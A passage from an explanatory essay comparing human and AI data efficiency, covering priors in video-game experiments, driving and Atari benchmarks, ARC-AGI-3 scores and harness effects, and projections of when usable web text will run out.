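Another possibility is that the genome specifies what the brain tries to achieve. Patel reports that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers this the more important product of evolution. In Marblestone's view, inborn rewards such as hunger, pain, curiosity and social approval determine what a person learns from experience. For example, a baby who enjoys faces and voices will learn far more language from the same afternoon than one who prefers other sights and sounds.

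Some evidence for this comes from Agent57, a DeepMind program that was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points. It beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some in which earlier programs had hardly scored. But it needed billions of frames, or years of nonstop play, so rewarding curiosity made hard games learnable but didn't make the program efficient. According to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, the LessWrong post that reworked LeCun's sum, Byrnes also seems to doubt that rewards explain much of the gap. He attributes most of it to a learning method that nobody has found yet.

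If the genome mainly holds learning rules and rewards, then crediting the human advantage to evolution and crediting it to a better learning algorithm are the same explanation. Evolution needed quadrillions of lives to find the algorithm, but a developer who worked it out some other way would not have to repeat that search. Learning rules are also priors about how to learn, and Chollet would not correct for priors of this kind.

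### A video game without its cues

Knowledge from earlier life is easier to test, because an experimenter can make it useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and opens a door. The only instructions were to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

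The researchers then changed the game's appearance to remove familiar cues one at a time. The layout and the shortest route stayed the same. A new group of 120 people recruited online played each version.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
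| Background textures that hide where the player can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Hidden platforms and ladders that also all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, so that objects don't stand out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The true slowdown is probably larger than the elevenfold difference in the table, because the slowest players may be missing from the average. So many people gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay.

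The most basic knowledge helped players most. They lost more time when objects didn't stand out than when they couldn't tell a key from a spike. By about two months old, infants expect the world to contain separate objects, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Knowledge that appears by two months could be inborn or learned very fast, and the experiment can't show which.

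Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. The game had hidden rewards elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much as the people.

To compare people with a machine, Dubey and colleagues used a smaller version of the climbing game, because the learning programs of the time couldn't finish the full one. People finished it in about 3,000 key inputs, while a program with a built-in curiosity reward needed about 4 million, or about 1,300 times as many. When the researchers replaced the familiar pictures with meaningless textures, people needed 6,500 inputs and the program still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600.

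Nobody tested people on the small game with every cue removed. If removing the cues slowed them elevenfold, as it did in the full game, they would still need about 120 times fewer inputs than the program. Some of that advantage would also come from prior knowledge, because they would still know that things fall, that the left key moves a character left and that games have goals. The researchers made another version with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled, and they struggled to finish it themselves despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

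In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave a program some of this knowledge. The program assumed from the start that a game contains objects, physical rules, agents and goals, and it learned a collection of Atari-style games about as quickly as people do. This shows that good starting assumptions can bring a program to human learning speed in simple games without any unusual learning method. The program used explicit models of each game instead of deep learning, so whether a neural network could do the same remains untested here.

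### Learning to drive

Driving is a harder case because the knowledge a teenager brings to it comes from a whole childhood. Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, and others say 30. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice is 600 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven roughly 300,000 times as far as the teenager, and Tesla's roughly 17 million times as far.

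A 16-year-old has also had about 80,000 waking hours in which to learn how objects move, what a pedestrian is likely to do and what a red light means. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's fleet has driven for 6.7 million hours, about 80 times as long, and Tesla's for about 330 million, about 4,000 times as long. Patel's estimate of three to four orders of magnitude already includes the teenager's childhood, so it fits Tesla's mileage but is too high for Waymo's.

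Mileage is also a poor measure of how much data a system needs. The totals include many miles that companies drove to carry passengers or customers drove for their own purposes, and they leave out the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo trains. The level of skill also differs, since new teenage drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, while Waymo needs cars that are safer than an average adult driver.

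The LessWrong post attributes much of the remaining difference to the cars' onboard computers. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for language, developers have to make up for such a small model with more miles of driving data.

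Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a fleet's entire history. In the comparison he considers fair, a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argues that no existing program could learn to drive this way. His reason is that this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do now, so a company would already have done it if it were possible.

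In reply, the post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The system would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of driving is still hundreds of times as much as a teenager's lessons, and the author accepts that AI still lacks some of the ideas needed to learn as people do. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether those ideas are small additions to present methods or a different method.

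Robotics has a version of this puzzle that doesn't involve the small computer. Patel notes that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, yet companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations without getting robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own.

### Machines that start from nothing

The game-playing system in that reply is EfficientZero V2, which beat the human score on the median Atari game after two hours of play. The human scores come from a professional games tester who had also practised each game for about two hours, but the program started with no knowledge of the world.

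It beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games. For example, it scored 112,000 to the tester's 36,000 on Crazy Climber, and 23,000 to 2,000 on Demon Attack. Most of its clear wins were in games that require quick reactions and award points often.

In nine of the games, the tester beat every deep-learning system in the comparison. Most of these games involve exploring a maze, waiting for the right moment or doing several things before scoring. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine with a limited air supply. EfficientZero V2 scored 2,000 and the tester scored 42,000. A person who sees the air gauge falling can guess that the submarine should surface, but the program has to learn this by running out of air.

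In games where knowledge of the world helps little, a program that starts with no prior knowledge can learn as much as a person from the same amount of play. This supports the idea that prior knowledge gives people much of their advantage.

Byrnes objects to counting only the two hours, because EfficientZero V2 also learns from replayed and imagined play. He compares it with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and other games by playing itself millions of times. Even if all but a hundred of those games had taken place in the program's "head", he would still consider the total important for understanding how it learned. People usually stop paying attention to the world while they replay a memory, which limits how much they can replay.

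A developer who is short of data can ignore this extra practice, as well as repeated passes through a text, but a comparison with human learning should include both.

Dreamer 4, the system that learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, is more like a teenager learning to drive. Its developers had 2,500 hours of video with a record of the players' key presses and mouse movements. In one experiment, they withheld that record for all but 100 hours, and the system still learned most of what it otherwise would have about how actions change the game. It had learned how the game world behaves mostly by watching, and needed much less data to connect that knowledge to the controls. But every hour of the video showed Minecraft, while very little of a teenager's childhood is about driving.

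### Counting examples from the prompt

A trained language model brings far more knowledge to a new task than an Atari program does. It can often use an invented notation correctly after one example, or unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. During this in-context learning, the model's attention layers extract what the new task requires from the examples in the prompt.

When the human is an educated adult, it is fairer to count only the examples of the new task that each learner needs, and a leading model and a person often need about the same number. But a training corpus of tens of trillions of tokens may already contain something very similar to the task, so a proper test needs tasks that neither learner has seen before.

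*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes such a test. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, set up a studio to make 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. This applies Chollet's proposal to compare learners with similar priors about the world.

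The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent on finding out how the game works. For each level:

score = (human baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished it on their first try. A player who takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the total can't exceed 100%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

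The foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Many testers did not finish, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows how quickly that changed.

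| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| By August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 70% | 100% |

The score for Opus 5 comes from Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

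### Why one model gets two scores

The two columns differ in what information the model can retain. A model needs software called a harness to pass it each new picture of the game and carry out its moves. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the harness also controls which tools the model can use and what it retains between requests.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps any notes a model writes but discards the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI found that the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, and it gradually lost track of what it had already tried.

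The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses each company's own tools for managing memory. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material instead of deleting it. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while writing only a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

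The adapted score is better for comparing a model's data efficiency with a person's, though the standard score is better for ranking models. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a learner that forgets its conclusions will need more actions however well it reasons. The adapted harness gives the model a memory without giving it any information about the games.

Some other harnesses do pass on their designers' knowledge. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University by designers who had studied three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore warns against treating scores from specially built harnesses as signs of general ability.

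### Fewer actions than people

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. Before the test came out, ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

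Astra's notes suggest that it does this by learning each game's rules and then planning with them, much as EfficientZero V2 does, but from a handful of observations instead of two hours of play. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that does something similar. The system, an entry in the foundation's annual competition, uses an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and runs on a single graphics card without internet access. It tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions, then saves the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. Playing the test games does not change the model's parameters. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, though Frieder designed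 it specifically for these tests.

Humans no longer show an advantage in data efficiency on games of this kind. When a person and a machine that both already know about objects, space and goals play an unfamiliar game, the machine needs about half as many actions. This suggests that most of the earlier gap came from machines lacking this knowledge at the start, rather than from neural networks being inherently slow learners.

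The result doesn't include the trillions of tokens that gave Astra its knowledge, or the computing Astra uses to think between moves. The highest-scoring run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

A developer could also train a model on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that the numbers stood for, although nobody had given it the colour code. The foundation designed the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 to be unlike the public ones so that such preparation would be less useful, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The foundation also points out that the games are small and predictable,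 with fixed goals, and so don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### New skills still take experts

Developers' spending suggests that prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the human advantage. If it did, a leading model should now learn a new profession about as easily as an educated adult does. But Patel writes that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year, and they advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and prepare market research.

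Patel uses this to answer the argument from evolution. If the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for what evolution gave us, a pretrained model should need no more data than a person to learn the next skill. But an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, and Patel says the models do.

Part of the reason is how developers train these skills. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever worked. If the model never gets the task right, there is nothing to strengthen, so experts first have to give it examples of good answers.

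But a company may hire more experts than its model needs. If it will sell the same skill to millions of customers, it can afford far more examples than the minimum, and it wants the model to handle unusual cases as reliably as common ones. People also get more help than Patel's comparison suggests. A new lawyer has had dozens of teachers and has read books by hundreds of authors, though that doesn't explain why a model should need so much help with Word files.

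Models may learn a game quickly and a trade slowly because a trade requires much more knowledge. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game fit into a page of notes, which the model can keep in its context for the whole game. What an experienced accountant knows about clients, exceptions and past mistakes would fill far more than a page, and much of it is hard to write down. Practice also changes a person's brain, so the next day's work builds on what came before. Astra's parameters don't change when it plays a game, so it will start the same game again as a beginner unless someone saves its notes.

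## When will human text run short, and how much would better data efficiency delay it?

Expert-written examples make up a small part of a language model's training data. Most of the text comes from the public web. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much of that web text developers could use, and it does not appear to have published a newer figure.

### Counting the usable text

*Will we run out of data?* bases its estimate on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's own median is 510 trillion, because the paper simulates many combinations of the uncertain values instead of multiplying the middle ones. Its 95% range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

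Two adjustments turn this raw total into the effective data stock:

- **Quality.** Much of the web is spam or badly written. Based on filtering experiments, the paper assumes that developers can use 10 to 40% of the text without making their models much worse.
- **Repetition.** The paper counts repeated passes as having 3 to 5 times as much text.

With middle values for both, the stock is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary gives a figure "on the order of" 300 trillion, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

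Most of those 300 trillion tokens are repetition. If each text counts four times, only about 75 trillion tokens are distinct text. DeepSeek-V4's corpus is already nearly half that size.

### Projecting demand

Epoch AI projected demand in two ways. The first extends the past growth of training datasets, which was 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The largest dataset in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, a dataset would reach 400 trillion tokens in 4.2 years, or some time in 2028.

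The second method starts from computing. At six operations per parameter for each token and 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens, D, in a compute-optimal run of C operations is:

D = √(20/6 × C)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ needs about 400 trillion. Epoch AI expected runs of the larger size in 2028. It gave the two methods equal weight and estimated an 80% chance that the stock would be fully used between 2026 and 2032.

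The projected date comes sooner if developers train small models on extra text, as they often do. Using five times the usual number of tokens per parameter moves it to 2027, and using a hundred times as many would have moved it to 2025. Meta used about ten times the usual number for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

After that date, developers could still make progress by enlarging their models while training them on the same 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the gains could match those normally produced by up to a hundredfold increase in computing, and would then level off.

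### Why the 2022 forecast came too early

In an earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that text would run out sooner. They expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, most probably in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They called their assumptions unrealistic because these left out major improvements in data efficiency. They gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040.

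The 2022 forecast was roughly accurate about demand for text but underestimated the supply. It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, so developers passed the estimated limit roughly when predicted, without running out of text.

Epoch AI attributes its revision to two findings. Researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues' results on reusing text in training raised the estimate another two- to fivefold. The combined 10- to 25-fold increase adds only 2.6 to 3.7 years if data use grows 2.4-fold a year.

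### Where things stand in late 2026

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets had kept growing from there at the rate Epoch AI gives, they would now contain well over 100 trillion. The largest published totals were 36 to 40 trillion in 2025, and DeepSeek-V4 used 33 trillion in 2026. Growth has stalled among the developers who publish their totals, but the leading American companies mostly don't publish theirs.

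Training compute gives a clue to how much text those companies use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By Epoch AI's formula, a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use 18 trillion tokens. A model trained with the same compute but five times as many tokens per parameter would use about 41 trillion, and one with a hundred times as many would use about 180 trillion. So even a model trained on an extreme amount of text for its size would use fewer than 300 trillion tokens.

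The true figures are probably lower, because the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*. But Kaplan's statement covers only *most* of the models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. In *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, Bell describes the talk and says developers called the problem the "pre-training wall".

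For a while, OpenAI's results fitted that prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss differed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then.

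Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as evidence that the gains from pretraining have not stopped. The result makes it hard to argue that a shortage of text is holding OpenAI back now. It is weaker evidence about the supply of human prose, because OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and code is one of the easiest kinds of text for a model to generate and check. A change of tokenizer may also have affected the older scores. Bigger models, better methods and new data could each have caused the improvement.

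Some of the new data is synthetic, and models can produce plenty of it. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models that train repeatedly on other models' writing can lose the rarer features of human text, and their own writing becomes more uniform. Synthetic data works best when something other than the model can check it. For example, a developer can get more reliable programs than the model usually writes by having it write a million and keeping those that pass their tests.

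Reinforcement learning uses checks in a similar way. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (2026), Dubois, who co-leads a team working on this stage of training, explains that OpenAI's first reasoning models practised mainly on mathematics and programming contests, where answers are easy to check. The company has since extended the method to messier real-world work. According to the interview's published summary, the data wall "has not fully arrived".

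This kind of training needs tasks and ways to grade them, which web pages seldom provide. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated workplaces for models to practise in. The 300 trillion figure doesn't measure how much of this material developers can get. They could be short of good accounting problems, for example, even with plenty of web text left.

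### What the measured gains measure

Researchers usually measure how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same level of ability, rather than how quickly developers are learning to do more with the text they have.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then described each model's ability as:

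ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with computing, and b covers everything else that makes a model better than others with the same budget. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a training method and a corpus. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of:

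e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first two generations of Llama imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. In the Epoch AI post, Anson Ho, who led that study, gives his own best guess as tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Gains in single cases can be larger. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching a DeepSeek-V4 base model with about a fiftieth of the computing.

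Kaplan thinks that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in capabilities in recent years, though computing is still perhaps the most important resource for research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that extra computing contributed more than algorithmic progress up to 2023.

None of these numbers measures how much less *text* a model needs. In Ho's formula, b rises when a developer finds better text, even if the learning method stays the same. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better text accounts for most of the apparent progress. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information from obscure old forum posts, but no benchmark tests for it.

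Patel and Han also found in their small-scale experiments that better text had saved more computing than better models had. Most of the newer collections they tested were selected more carefully from the same archive of web pages. Stricter selection makes each token more useful but leaves fewer of them, so this progress can bring a shortage closer.

A method that saves computing can increase the demand for text. According to the Epoch AI post, one of the two changes behind most of the measured savings was DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. A developer who switched to the new rule got a better model from the same amount of computing, but needed more than three times as much text.

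*Will we run out of data?* acknowledges that nobody knows what share of the gains comes from using less data. Patel doubts that models have become much more data-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data.

### How much time a gain would buy

Suppose the largest corpus has 40 trillion tokens, the effective stock is 300 trillion, and demand grows 2.5-fold a year. The stock then lasts:

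ln(300/40) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.2 years

The stock would run out in early 2029 counting from now, or in 2027 counting from 2025, when Meta reported its 40-trillion-token corpus. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would last one year and a stock of 1,000 trillion would last 3.5 years, so a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only two and a half years.

A new method that makes each token as useful as G tokens are now has the same effect as having G times as much text. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, it delays the shortage by ln G ÷ ln 2.5 years. The table also shows the result if demand grows only 1.5-fold a year.

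| One-time gain in data efficiency | Extra years at 2.5-fold growth | Extra years at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, about the limit Kim and colleagues project | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 10-fold, as in the Slowrun contest | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 120-fold, a generous total for several known methods | 5.2 | 11.8 |
| 10,000-fold, the low end of Frank's data gap | 10.1 | 22.7 |
| 100,000-fold, the high end | 12.6 | 28.4 |

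At the faster growth rate, even a method that closed the whole data gap would delay the shortage by only 10 to 13 years.

For the same reason, adding more text would delay the shortage only briefly. Private messages and closed social networks would raise the raw total from about 500 trillion tokens to 3,000 trillion, if developers could overcome the legal and privacy problems. Epoch AI estimates that this would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would add only about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

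Some of the delays in the table are too long because they count the benefit of rereading twice. The 300 trillion tokens already include it. If a tenfold gain in data efficiency includes a factor of four from repeated passes, only the remaining factor of 2.5 is new, and it delays the shortage by one year instead of 2.5 years. Better data efficiency also can't supply facts that a model has never read. A model as data-efficient as a child might speak fluently after 100 million words, but it would still need to read about Bolivian tax law to answer questions on it.

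The longest of these delays are probably underestimates, because demand for text is unlikely to keep growing 2.5-fold a year for that long. By the square-root formula, such growth requires 6.25 times as much computing every year, or more than three billion times as much after 12 years. Developers would run out of chips, electricity or money first. Demand for text would then grow more slowly, and the remaining stock would last longer. If data efficiency improved 10,000-fold or more, text would in practice no longer limit developers.

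Efficiency gains that continue every year delay the shortage longer than a single jump. If each token becomes 1.5 times as useful every year, the need for text grows about 1.7-fold a year (2.5/1.5) instead of 2.5-fold, and the stock lasts 3.9 years instead of 2.2. If tokens double in usefulness every year, it lasts nine years. If they become 2.5 times as useful every year, the need for text stops growing and the stock never runs out.

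Ho's sixfold yearly reduction in computing comes close to that point if it is split equally between model size and data. The data needed would then fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year, and the stock of text would last for decades. This conversion is optimistic because some of the reduction came from choosing better text and some from methods that use more text.

These gains can't simply be subtracted from the historical trend, because corpora grew 2.4-fold a year while methods were already improving. Developers used the improvements to build stronger models and kept adding text as well. To stop that growth, data efficiency would have to improve faster than it did then, or developers would have to accept slower improvement from pretraining. A third possibility, which may already be happening, is that developers improve models in other ways. Published corpora have stayed between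 33 and 40 trillion tokens since 2025 while models have improved rapidly, partly because developers now put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

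## Is the human figure a floor, a ceiling or a poor guide?

With a large enough gain in data efficiency, a shortage of text would no longer limit AI developers, and people are the best evidence that such a gain is possible. How much a forecaster can infer from people depends on whether the human amount of data is a floor (the least any learner could manage with), a ceiling (the most a good enough learner needs) or no useful limit.

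### What a brain proves

The case for treating the human figure as a ceiling is that people become competent adults on roughly 93 million words, plus whatever their senses supply. Because a brain is a physical object, nothing in physics rules out a machine that learns as well as a person does, so some machine could learn what an adult knows from about the same input.

Both premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion applies only to machines that have everything the brain has, including an inherited prior. That prior fits in a genome of less than a gigabyte, so a developer who had it wouldn't need trillions of tokens to replace it, but finding it is hard.

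The machine might also have to be as big as a brain. Aidan Smith, a co-founder of the start-up Flapping Airplanes, suspects that data-efficient models will be larger than today's because the brain uses more computation per token, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026).

Children also choose much of their data, so the human example doesn't show that 93 million words of fixed text are enough for anything. A model trained on a transcript of everything one person ever heard could fail badly even if the human figure is a ceiling.

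The human example also doesn't show when anyone will build such a machine. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and by some measures aircraft still haven't caught up. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* estimates that a monarch butterfly travels 100 to 600 kilometres on a kilojoule of energy. The best machine it considered, a model aircraft called the Spirit of Butts' Farm, travels 32 metres on the same energy. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence about what engineers could achieve, since the sample is small and none of the designs aimed purely at saving energy. But airlines carry billions of passengers without matching the butterfly's efficiency, and AI developers might likewise succeed with systems that need more data than a child does.

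Evolution's success doesn't show that a human-like way of learning is easy to find. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) pointed out that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. This would be true even if evolution produced a human-like learner on only one planet in a trillion. Octopuses are some evidence against extreme luck, because they solve problems and their last common ancestor with people had a very simple nervous system, though no octopus has learned a language.

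### Why would people be the best possible learners?

The human figure is a floor only if no learner could manage with much less data than people use. The argument for this is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to select for fast learning, because a young animal that needs fewer close calls to learn which snakes to avoid is more likely to survive. People also have only a couple of decades to learn how to make a living.

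Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, and it shaped the brain under limits that a data centre doesn't have. The brain runs on about 20 watts, around a fifth of the energy a resting body uses. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A machine without these limits could do far more computation on each example.

Evolution is also unlikely to have done much to cut the number of words a child needs. Speech is available to anyone within earshot, so a child who could manage with half as much would gain little. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so natural selection can hardly have adapted the brain to learn from text.

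Some children hear perhaps a tenth as many words as others and still learn to talk, which is also evidence against treating the average human figure as a floor. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and are just as intelligent. But signs are language too, and a child in a signing family may see a great many of them, which weakens the example.

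There must be some minimum, because a learner can't know arbitrary facts that it has neither inherited nor observed. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate allows a rough guess at it for English. A speaker has to retain about 12.5 million bits, and at 4 bits a token a word of text carries about 5.3 bits:

12.5 million bits ÷ 5.3 bits a word ≈ 2.3 million words

A learner that started with no knowledge of English would need at least that much text, and in practice more, because most of the information in a conversation is about its topic rather than about English. The estimate of 12.5 million bits could also be several times too high or too low. Even so, the minimum is about a fortieth of what an 18-year-old has taken in, so a learner could need much less text than a person does.

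Machines already learn some games from as little play as people need, or less. But nobody has built a machine that learns a first language from fewer words than a child needs, so the human figure could still be a floor for language, though no good argument supports that.

### Companies that want to beat the brain

Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026, when the lab was two months old and had 11 staff. Its founders see the brain as a minimum standard to beat. They are betting that AI can learn from less data than a person takes in, which would mean the human figure is not a floor. The Decoder reports that the lab is considering new loss functions, and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the method that nearly all neural networks use to adjust their parameters.

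According to The Decoder, the lab estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. TBPN Digest gives the lab's figure for learning *new tasks* as thousands of times. Both figures could be right if the larger one covers everything a person or model has learned from and the smaller one covers only the data for the new task. The stated aim of a 1,000-fold improvement would roughly close the smaller gap but leave most of the larger one.

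The founders of Flapping Airplanes make a stronger commercial argument than their investor, the venture capital firm Sequoia. They say that companies in robotics, scientific discovery and trading want AI for problems where they have little data, and a bigger collection of web pages wouldn't help them much. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn explains Sequoia's investment by saying, "There is only one Internet, and we've run out of it." That is premature, since the largest published corpora are still well short of Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock.

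Other start-ups have related aims. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation to look for designs that need far less training data. Netholabs wants to match "biological efficiency" by recording the brain activity and behaviour of living animals and training models on the recordings. Flapping Airplanes aims to surpass the brain rather than copy it. These are all plans, and the size of the investments shows only that investors find it plausible that the human figure is a ceiling.

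### A model is not one person

The third reading is that the human figure is a poor guide. The best argument for it is that developers want a model with broader knowledge than one person has, so that it can write software, explain a contract in Portuguese and discuss the side effects of a drug.

Suppose a model had to know as much as 10,000 adults, each with a different speciality. By the age of 18, each has taken in about 124 million tokens at the middle estimate, so even if no two of them had ever heard the same sentence:

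10,000 people × 124 million tokens ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

DeepSeek-V4's corpus is about 27 times as large as that, rather than 270,000 times. If each specialist has taken in a billion tokens after years of study, the ratio falls to about three.

So breadth could account for most of the headline gap. This calculation overstates the effect of breadth, because the 10,000 people would have heard much the same everyday talk, and current models don't match every specialist. Breadth also can't explain why models do worse than children when both get the same number of words, as the BabyLM entries do on conversation and knowledge of the world. But the calculation does show that we shouldn't expect any learner, however good, to become a chatbot like today's from a corpus of 100 million words.

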